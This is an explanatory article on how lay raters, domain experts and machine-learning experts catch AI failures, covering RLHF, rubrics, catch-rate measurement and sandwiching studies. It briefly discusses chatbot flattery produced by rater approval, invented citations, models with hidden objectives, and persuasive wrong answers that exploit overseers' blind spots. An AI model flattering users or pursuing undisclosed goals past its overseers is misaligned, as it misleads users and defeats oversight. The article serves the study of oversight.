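# Which AI failures lay raters, domain experts and machine-learning experts catch

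## Who oversees AI systems, and what they are asked to notice

A human overseer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is anyone whose judgement of what the system produces or does is used to train, evaluate, approve or correct it. Overseers include a contractor who picks the better of two chatbot answers, a lawyer who checks an AI-drafted contract, and a researcher who examines a new model for signs of dishonesty before its release. These people know different things, so one would expect them to catch different mistakes.

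Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what her 74-year-old mother, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take for a sore knee. The chatbot praises her for asking a thoughtful question, recommends 800 milligrams of ibuprofen every four hours, and cites a clinical trial that never took place. The recommended dose adds up to 4,800 milligrams a day, four times the usual limit for over-the-counter ibuprofen. The chatbot also fails to warn her that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and this omission may well be the error that puts her mother in hospital.

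A pharmacist would probably notice the wrong dose and the missing warning at once, but might never look up the trial. The daughter could catch the dose error by reading the packet and the false citation by searching for the trial, but the answer gives her no reason to do either. She is also unlikely to notice that a warning is missing if she has never heard of it. A researcher who trains language models might check the citation first, because these models are known to invent references, and would recognise the compliment as something that training on human approval tends to produce. The researcher may know no more about ibuprofen than the daughter does. These are guesses based on what each person knows, and only experiments can settle whether real people divide the faults this way.

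### Where human judgement enters

Oversight of AI systems today "bottoms out in human judgement", according to Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find that human judgement is involved at every stage of training a model to behave as people want, from choosing the data to supervising the finished system in use.

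The best-known way to bring human judgment into AI training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Raters read two answers to the same question and choose one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score *r* that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly. The scores therefore reflect both what raters notice and what they miss. If raters enjoy compliments, compliments raise the score. If none of them knows about warfarin, they will choose each of two answers that differ only in the warning about half the time, so the scores will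 come out equal and training will not push the model to include the warning.

With a grading rubric, an expert decides what to look for before grading begins. A professional writes an ideal answer to a question and then a detailed checklist of what makes it ideal, and a person or another model can grade new answers against the list. Developers want these checklists for work that has no automatic test. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a magazine feature on the people who do this work, explains that a computer can check whether a program runs, but that no such check exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. If a rubric includes the line "mentions the bleeding risk with warfarin", a grader who knows no pharmacology can spot the omission. However, the checklist does not cover faults that its writer did not foresee.

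Red-teamers try to provoke a model into dangerous or faulty behaviour, and must recognise that behaviour when it occurs. The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document that Anthropic released with these models it developed, describes tests of chemical and biological risk by panels of domain experts and non-experts, who scored what they got from the model on standard rubrics.

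Once a system is in use, people oversee it mostly by approving its work, as when a doctor signs a drafted letter or a programmer accepts a suggested change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and steps in at exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. Approving each decision is getting harder because AI agents, systems that carry out long chains of actions by themselves, do more than anyone can approve step by step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead recommends approval at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, together with monitoring and review in batches. Even at those points, a person may approve an agent's work after checking only the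 agent's own summary of it. A human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop", according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

Audits before release give overseers much more evidence, of kinds that preference raters never see. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's system card draws on reports from pilot use, a review of the training data, an automated audit of the model's behaviour and analyses of its internal workings. Outside auditors may get some of this privileged material too. When METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

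### Who does the work in 2026

Thousands of contractors at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI gave early chatbots much of their fluency by writing example answers and rating the chatbots' own. According to the feature in 凤凰网, the industry came to worry that chatbots trained on such ratings sounded clever but were too unreliable to be of much use. Developers responded by spending billions of dollars on professionals who could define good work in their own fields.

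Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, now pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or an average of more than $130 each a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Rates at the top of the market are far higher. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that annualised revenue from AI training at Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, rose from at most $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year.

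Anthropic still engages general crowd workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms generated around 133 million exchanges with its models, and that outside vendors, not Anthropic, did the vetting.

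The same person can move from writing ideal answers to grading chatbot conversations within days. The feature in 凤凰网 follows a content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her work to AI and took a job through Mercor. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and checklists, and each task took several hours. The project stopped two days after she started. Her next assignment, which required no knowledge of marketing, was to grade conversations between a chatbot and its users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

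### Three kinds of overseer

A lay rater is an overseer with no special training in the subject of the output or in machine learning. A domain expert has training in the subject of the output, such as a physician for a medical answer, a lawyer for a brief, or a programmer for code. A machine-learning expert knows how developers train and evaluate AI systems and how those systems tend to fail.

Whether someone is a lay rater, a domain expert or a machine-learning expert depends on the output they are checking. A cardiologist who reads an AI's advice on a lease is a lay rater. A physician who builds diagnostic models is both a domain expert and a machine-learning expert, and so is an AI researcher who reviews code for a training run. A programmer may have written software for twenty years without learning anything about how language models come to behave as they do. When nobody has both domain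 and machine-learning knowledge, an organisation can pair people who each have one. Anthropic did this in a 16-hour exercise that paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models. Their task was to devise defences against engineered pathogens, not to check a model's work, but the same pairing could be used for checking.

People with the same label can also differ widely in expertise. A dermatologist is a doctor but may be rusty on warfarin, and a first-year associate is a lawyer but has far less experience than a senior partner. Familiarity with AI output matters separately from specialty and seniority, because AI systems can make different mistakes from people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI research agent that builds a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file scheming_test.py, which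 tips off the model under test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer who has only checked human work may not think to look at the file name.

Overseers are limited by more than what they know. Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision: "expertise-limited verification", biased judgement, contested values, limited attention and weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Even a pharmacist can miss a wrong dose when tired. When experts catch more failures than lay raters, expertise may explain the difference, but so could time or motivation.

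### The failures, and what it takes to see them

Some failures are in the text of the answer itself. To catch a *false statement*, such as the ibuprofen dose, a reader needs either knowledge of the subject or a reliable source to check. A *fabricated source* is a citation to a document that does not exist, or to a real one that does not contain what the answer attributes to it. Readers can often catch one without expertise if they have access to the right database, some time, and enough suspicion to search.

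An *omission* is something missing that the output should have contained. An overseer can't find it by checking the answer's sentences, since all of them may be true. To notice it, the overseer needs to know independently what a complete answer contains, either from their own training or from someone else's rubric.

*Faulty reasoning* means that the conclusion does not follow, even where the premises are correct. To catch it, the overseer must be able to see and follow the steps. Ordinary arithmetic is sometimes enough for this, but rarely for a legal argument or a mathematical proof. *Code defects* are a little different because a computer can run the code, so a lay user will quickly find out that a button does nothing. Finding a security hole that no test covers requires a programmer who knows the relevant kind of attack and can read the surrounding code.

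A *persuasive wrong answer* is one whose wording, structure or apparent evidence makes an overseer more likely to accept it. It can contain any of the faults above. Reading it closely may only increase the overseer's confidence in it, so the overseer needs an independent way to check it, such as prior knowledge, a second source or a calculation done from scratch.

A model with a *hidden objective*, a goal it pursues but does not disclose, may produce output with nothing wrong in it. For example, a chatbot might lean slightly towards one manufacturer's painkillers, and a pharmacist who checked its recommendations one at a time could approve them all. The lean would show up only over many conversations, in the training data or in the model's internal workings. An overseer therefore needs access to these and an understanding of how training could have produced such a goal.

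A *specification failure* occurs when a system does what someone told or rewarded it to do, but not what they wanted. Bridgers (2024) gives an everyday example in *Scalable Oversight*, in which a parent says they don't want to see anything on the floor and comes back to find all the toys piled on the bed. The parent needs no expertise to see what went wrong, because they know what the instruction was for. The chatbot's flattery may also be a specification failure, if raters rewarded answers that pleased them and the developer wanted answers that helped. Tracing the flattery to that cause requires knowing what the training rewarded, so the person who can tell that a result is unwanted is often not the person who can explain it.

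### Scalable oversight and shared blind spots

Scalable oversight means both the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people could not reliably judge unaided and the methods for doing so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two descriptions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) were concerned with making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), were concerned with supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Extra staff help much more when there is too much to read than when the work is too hard to judge.

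Most of the proposed remedies use AI to help the overseer, for instance by having one model criticise another's answer, or having two models argue opposite cases before a human judge. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production.

Comparisons between lay and expert overseers are relevant because laypeople today are in roughly the position that experts may occupy later, overseeing systems that know more than they do. Bowman and colleagues base their research programme on this analogy. In their experiments, known as sandwiching, non-experts supervise such a model and experts then judge the result. The analogy is limited because experts can still correct laypeople, but for some tasks nobody may be able to correct the experts. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish tasks that people judge well even when they cannot state the criteria,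 such as whether a picture contains a bus, from tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They place much of AI safety research in the second group, including the question of what an experiment on one model implies about the next.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, models the human overseer as a function from a question to a probability distribution over answers. If the overseer's errors are random rather than systematic, a protocol can correct for them by asking the question enough times. For example, if eleven raters each give the wrong verdict on a yes-or-no question 30% of the time, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong only about 8% of the time. With twenty-five raters, the figure drops below 2%.

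If all the raters misjudge the same 30% of questions, their majority vote is wrong on 30%, whether there are eleven raters or a thousand. These are correlated errors, mistakes that overseers tend to make on the same items. They are worse than random errors partly because they are hard to see from outside, since the raters' agreement looks like reliability. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in research, where ten papers may each suggest that a new model is safe but all rest on one mistaken assumption. For the daughter's question about ibuprofen, a second opinion from someone who has also never heard of the interaction with warfarin would not help catch it, while one pharmacist would settle the question. If a developer trains the chatbot on the approval of people who all lack this knowledge, the training does not discourage the errors they miss.

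## How to measure what an overseer catches

Researchers can test whether a pharmacist catches faults that the daughter misses by showing both of them answers whose faults are already known and counting what each one flags. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty outputs that an overseer flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags.

A catch rate means little on its own, because someone who rejects everything scores 100%. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models act as overseers, checking restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant behind each recommendation claimed to have checked it. Together, the models rejected more than 99% of the wrong recommendations, however detailed the claims. But as the claims grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations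 rejected by the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring both, to penalise indiscriminate suspicion.

### Sensitivity and threshold

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how often people catch an AI judge's errors and how often they reject its correct scores. The researchers recruited 12 experts from universities in Taiwan, all with at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. The experts first scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons for the same videos and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but hadn't told them about the *planted errors*, which were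 scores the researchers had moved at least two points from what the AI gave. After screening, 26 planted errors remained. The experts caught 44% of them, meaning they rated their agreement 1 or 2, and gave equally low ratings to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

The usual way to combine the two rates comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It gives a sensitivity index:

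*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer, who flags any output that arouses more than a threshold amount. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound outputs and another for faulty ones. Faulty outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the curves overlap. *d′* is the distance between the two peaks, and when it is zero, the overseer flags faulty and sound outputs equally often. For the experts in *EduPanel*, *z*(44%) is about −0.15 and *z*(10%) is about −1.28, so *d′* is about 1.13.

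The assumption of two equally wide bell curves fits these experts fairly well. It implies that they should doubt a random planted error more than a random correct score about 79% of the time, and Dong and colleagues measured 77%.

An overseer can catch more faults by lowering their threshold for flagging, without getting better at telling good outputs from bad. With the same *d′* of 1.13, an overseer who flags 30% of sound outputs would catch about 73% of the faulty ones, while one who flags only 1% of sound outputs would catch about 12%. So if physicians catch more errors than patients do, we should also check whether they raise more false alarms. AI assistance can move the threshold too. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an AI system that recommends an answer changes how much evidence analysts require before they decide, whereas "hypothesis-driven" assistance keeps their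 threshold close to what it is without AI.

An overseer who catches all five errors in a small test has a catch rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. The standard correction adds half a catch to the count and one to the number of errors, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or about 92%. This makes *z* finite, but five errors are still too few to show whether the overseer is excellent or was lucky.

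### Why overall accuracy hides failures

Suppose that someone with the *EduPanel* experts' catch and false-alarm rates checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 95 | 117 |
| Approved | 28 | 855 | 883 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This overseer judges 877 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 87.7%. A colleague who approved all 1,000 without reading them would score 95%. When most outputs are sound, accuracy mostly reflects how overseers judge the sound ones, and an overseer can miss more than half of the faults with little effect on the score.

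The number of false alarms also matters to whoever has to deal with the flags. In the table, 22 of the 117 flags are right, or about one in five. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were faulty, about four in five of the same overseer's flags would be right, but overall accuracy would fall to 67%. The overseer's skill would be unchanged, so accuracy figures from studies with different shares of faulty outputs are not comparable.

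### Noticing a fault and correcting it

The experts in *EduPanel* could revise their own scores after marking their agreement with the AI. They did so in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own rating.

This result reflects less badly on the experts than it seems to, because an expert whose first rating was already right should have kept it, however bad the AI's score was. But it does show that a catch rate doesn't measure what happens after the catch. A physician may doubt a dose in an AI-drafted letter and still sign the letter, or may change the dose to another wrong one. A good study therefore records separately whether the overseer flags the fault, whether they try to fix it, and whether the output is right afterwards.

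### When two overseers miss the same things

A second overseer helps only by catching faults the first one misses. If either can flag an output, the pair's catch rate is the sum of their individual catch rates minus the share of faults that both catch. Suppose each catches 44% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.56 × 0.56, or about 31%, so the pair catches about 69%. If they miss the same faults, the pair still catches 44%. If they never catch the same fault, as might happen when one knows only pharmacology and the other only how language models fail, the pair catches 88%.

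A second overseer also adds false alarms. If each overseer wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, independently of the other, the pair flags 19%. If their misses are also independent, *d′* rises only from 1.13 for one overseer to 1.36 for the pair, because much of the higher catch rate comes from flagging more outputs overall. If they miss the same faults but raise independent false alarms, adding the second overseer lowers *d′* to 0.73.

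Real overseers tend to fall between these cases. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians answered each of 319 medical exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong. One clinician answered every question and agreed with the answer key on 52%. Nine others divided the questions among themselves and agreed with the key on 54%. If the mistakes had been independent, both clinicians would have missed the key's answer on about 71 questions, but they both missed it on 97. Such an overlap could arise just because some questions are harder than others. Both clinicians had also read the same GPT-4 answer, which may have misled them in the same way. The key may also be wrong in places, or may reflect American practice, whereas most of the clinicians had trained in Britain.

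*EduPanel* contains a more extreme case, which the researchers did not plant. One video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA replication happens in a stage called prophase I, although it actually happens before the division begins. The AI judge caught the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If each expert had had an independent 44% chance of noticing the error, all 12 would have missed it about once in a thousand times. For a person who works alongside an AI checker, the more useful figure may be their accuracy on items that the model gets wrong, which Shi, Christ and colleagues measure.

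### Planted and natural errors

If the AI judge had also missed the meiosis error, nobody would have counted it. The main weakness of studies that use natural errors is that they count only the errors someone found, which makes the catch rate look too high. Researchers who plant errors know how many there are and can include as many of each type as they need.

However, researchers who plant errors also set the difficulty of the test, often without meaning to. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, so the overall figure of 44% depends on the mix of error sizes. The researchers also dropped any planted error that required knowledge from outside the video. This was a reasonable way to make the test fair, but it removed the cases where a biologist would have had the greatest advantage over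 a lay rater. The study therefore measures how well teachers check an AI's marking, but provides very little evidence about what subject knowledge adds.

For part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 draft wrong solutions to science questions, then asked experts, most of them with PhDs, to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and time to search the internet. Such errors are useful for testing whether expertise helps, but a model that is not trying to deceive may rarely make errors this subtle. The 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws* warns that its mix of errors may also differ from the mix in the output of deceptive models.

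Experiments also tend to contain far more faults than everyday work, and people who expect faults may look harder. *EduPanel* originally altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores. In *FindTheFlaws*, the clinicians learned partway through that the model had got only 20% of the questions right. The clinician who answered every question agreed with 69% of the model's answers before learning this and 58% afterwards, while that clinician's agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians showed no such change, and the questions before and after were different, so this is only weak evidence. Still, a catch rate from a study full of errors may overestimate what a physician would catch after approving 50 good letters in a row.

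### Who checks the experts' answers

Every catch rate depends on *reference labels*, the verdicts that researchers treat as correct. These usually come from experts, so using them to test experts is circular. If the 12 teachers' first ratings had served as the reference in *EduPanel*, any objection to the meiosis video would have counted as a false alarm. Dong and colleagues instead had one researcher settle the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. This avoids testing the experts against their own first ratings, but it gives the AI some influence over the scores used to judge it.

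Throwing out disputed items doesn't solve the problem either. Recchia and colleagues set aside the 97 medical questions on which neither clinician had agreed with the key, because they could not tell who was wrong. This is sensible for building a clean dataset to test models. But it guarantees that at least one clinician agreed with the key on every remaining question, so their combined record on those questions is perfect regardless of their real blind spots.

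Expert answers can be unreliable. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions for testing AI models. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published research and found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

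The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), who created the exam, responded with their own figures in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They acknowledge that they had not expected reviewers to verify every solution in full, and estimate that experts dispute 15.4% of the public questions and about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. They also report that sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled a question, so a vote cannot show whether a lone dissenter is right or wrong.

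*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later and more thorough check, passed even fewer questions. It combined expert review with repeated attempts by AI models, and it passed 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions concerned only notation or the worked explanation, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong. But after the corrections, eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher. Experts made the final decisions on the corrections, but models had helped with the checking, so some of this gain could come from revisions that moved the answer key towards the models' own answers.

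One of the corrected questions was about speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models in which a draft model proposes words and a main model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the main model accepts the proposed words when the same model is used for both roles. The answer in the key was less than 100%, because of tiny numerical differences between calculations on the chip. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is what the algorithm implies in theory. Under the old key, a machine-learning expert who understood the algorithm perfectly would have been marked wrong.

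A computer can confirm many defects in code without relying on anyone's opinion. For the programming part of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert bugs into working programs and kept only the altered programs that failed the original tests. But the programmers they hired still disagreed with each other or with the original label on 32 of the problems, and a computer science lecturer had to decide.

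### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

The daughter might reject the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen because its flattery annoys her. A study that asked only whether the answer was faulty would credit her with a catch, although she had noticed neither the overdose nor the missing warning. If the next answer were just as dangerous but less flattering, she might accept it.

To separate a lucky rejection from a real catch, researchers need a record of what is wrong and where. The five collections in *FindTheFlaws* provide this in different ways:

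| Collection | Where the errors come from | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | GPT-4 altered correct solutions, and the researchers reviewed them | The number of the faulty step and an explanation |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate-level science) | Experts revised deceptive solutions that GPT-4 had drafted | The number of the first faulty step |
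| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4 made the errors itself while answering | Clinicians' descriptions of the faulty reasoning |
| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 inserted bugs and wrote arguments for and against each program | Programmers' comments on what is wrong with the arguments |
| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for opposite answers | Experts' verdict on each sentence, with explanations |

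The overseer must then say whether the solution is faulty and identify any error. Recchia and colleagues use a language model to decide whether the overseer's description matches the error on record. In the medical collection, a single clinician who took this test identified the recorded error in 34% of the flawed answers, compared with 80% for the best AI model. The clinician's score may be low partly because clinicians disagree about what is wrong with an answer.

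Flawed reasoning was especially hard to catch when it led to the right conclusion. In one test, every argument reached the right conclusion about whether a program worked but misdescribed the code, so an overseer who checked only the conclusion would have passed them all. The expert baseline for identifying the mistake was 26%, and the best model reached 40%.

Chen and colleagues use a simpler version of the same idea. Their overseer models had to give a reason for each rejection, and in 98% of the catches the reason was the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. This is good evidence that the models had found the real faults, even though some also rejected most of the correct recommendations.

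### An experiment with all three groups

Separate studies of patients, lawyers and programmers cannot show which group catches which errors, because the studies also differ in their items, time limits and mix of errors. A *crossed* design removes these differences by having every group judge the same items. The study by Chen and colleagues used this design with five AI models. Each model judged a correct and a faulty version of 19 tasks, with eight forms of presentation and three repetitions, for 4,560 judgements in all. People remember what they have read, so in a study of people, half of each group would see the faulty version of an item and the other half the correct one.

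The items would need to cover each type of failure in several fields. Physicians, lawyers and programmers could then judge every item, alongside lay raters and machine-learning experts. Comparing the same lawyer's results on contracts and on prescriptions would help to separate legal knowledge from general carefulness. Machine-learning experts who also practise medicine or law would need a separate group.

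All participants should have the same time, search tools and evidence. If only the machine-learning experts could inspect a model's training data, their success at finding hidden objectives might come from that access rather than their expertise. Equal pay is harder to arrange, because a rate that suits a lay rater may be too low to keep an attorney attentive if they can earn $400 an hour elsewhere. Paying everyone the attorney's rate would be expensive, but differences between the groups would be less likely to result from low pay.

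For every item, participants would say whether it is faulty, how confident they are, where the fault lies and how they would fix it. The researchers could then calculate a catch rate, a false-alarm rate and a *d′* for each group on each type of failure, count correct fixes separately, and see which faults both groups in each pair missed. If physicians beat lay raters by the same margin on everything, including the contracts, the likely explanation would be greater care or general ability. A lead on wrong doses and missing warnings but not on invented citations would probably come from their medical training.

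## Lay overseers judging a model that knows more than they do

A lay overseer who doesn't know the answer can still cross-examine the model, look things up, or ask for the opposing argument. Since 2022, several experiments have tested how many wrong answers people catch in these ways. None set out to compare lay people with machine-learning experts, and domain experts mostly just wrote the questions and answer keys.

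### Sandwiching, from proposal to procedure

The idea of sandwiching comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was thinking about GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It had been trained on so much writing about illness that it seemed capable of better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. People who knew less about illness than GPT-3 would have trouble getting its best advice and telling whether they had got it.

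Cotra suggested practising oversight on tasks where a model knows more than some people but less than others. Researchers would look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For example, they might first train a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people fluent in both languages, then try to get equally good translations using only people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other. Cotra also proposed having people who can't program supervise a model that writes code, as many non-programmers now do in practice when they direct AI agents to build software.

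Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure:

1. The researchers choose a task that experts do well, but on which neither the non-experts nor the model is reliable alone.
2. The non-experts question, instruct or retrain the model however they like. They get no help from the experts, not even from material the experts have already written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model does the task well.
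4. The experts then judge the result, ideally against a model they have supervised themselves.
5. If the result falls short, the researchers change the method and start again.

The ban on expert help is essential because, for a method to succeed, non-experts must be able to trust it on the first attempt, with no one to check their work afterwards.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues simplified the procedure in two ways for their own experiment. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Ten people, hired through Surge AI for at least $20 an hour, worked in two groups of five. One group answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other answered questions from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long.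 This second group had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, but the model had the full text.

Participants decided what to ask the model and could press a button to erase the conversation from its memory. They then chose one of four answers and stated their confidence. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer, which real overseers would not. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 percentage points between the first and second halves of the work.

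The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from 2022, so the scores are now of historical interest:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Estimate for experts (MMLU) or readers without a time limit (QuALITY) | 90% | 94% |

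These figures exclude one person from each group who, working alone, scored far higher than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and beat the model. A sandwiching experiment needs lay participants who are less capable than the model, so the exclusion is reasonable. But it leaves only four people per task, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it makes it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help.

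The participants also became overconfident on MMLU. With the model, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the four participants' votes were weighted by confidence, their combined confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but they were wrong on about one in five of those.

### Judging the model or deferring to it

People and the model together did better than either alone. This suggests that the participants had learned to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, but they could also have got this result by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

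Suppose that a participant either knows the answer to an MMLU question or guesses among the four options. To score 57% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer to everything else, and it is right on 57% of those questions too, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 76%. The participants scored 75%, so they could have reached the MMLU result without any skill at spotting the model's mistakes, although the calculation can't show what they did. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, and the participants scored 77%, possibly because they could check what the model said against the story.

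Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the original conversations and found some support for this explanation. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering wrongly. In a second dataset from the same experimenters, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination exposed the model's errors, one might expect longer conversations to lead to correct answers more often. However, people also ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference. Recchia and colleagues conclude only that selective deference may explain some of the gain.

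If it does, the gain should shrink as models improve, because it depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't.

### How wide the knowledge gap can be

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how little a lay overseer may have to contribute. Specialists wrote the questions in 2023 and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent more than half an hour on each question on average and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Experts who had or were working towards PhDs in the subject got 65%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports an expert score of 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts themselves identified.

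Random guessing would score 25%. If people guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, the non-experts worked out about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

Searching probably failed because of how the specialists designed the questions. Many require several steps of scientific reasoning, and a search engine can supply a fact for one step without showing which other facts matter or how they fit together. Someone from outside the field may not know what to search for, or may find two relevant pages and be unable to tell which applies. This is an inference, because the scores don't show where the searches went wrong. GPQA was also designed to make the gap between specialists and outsiders as wide as possible. Searching can be enough for a simpler question, and the daughter could find the maximum dose of ibuprofen online in less than half an hour.

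When GPQA came out, the best model scored 39%. About a year later, models outscored the experts. The usual test now is GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a public leaderboard, no longer adds new models because scores have levelled off at around 95%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

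Questions like these no longer suit sandwiching, which needs experts who know more than the model. A lay person who accepted every answer from GPT-6 Astra would score 96%. To score higher, they would have to find the one answer in about 27 that differs from the key, and some of those differences may be errors in the key.

### When the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues wanted to know how well people do when they can't rely on their own knowledge, so they chose questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language that very few people know. Each question had two possible answers.

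In their first study, 192 paid participants from the research platform Prolific answered one question on each subject. They made an initial guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They could not use the web. The researchers had already asked the model every question directly, and gave each participant three questions it had got right and one it had got wrong. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. A tutorial taught them techniques earlier participants had found useful, such as resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately.

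Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. The model had been wrong on 192 questions, and participants answered 72 of these (38%) correctly. To reach 71% overall, they must also have failed to accept the model's answer on about 18% of the questions it had got right. They therefore gained 72 correct answers by departing from the model and lost about 100. These rates give a sensitivity, *d′*, of about 0.6, roughly half that of the teachers who checked an AI's marking in *EduPanel*.

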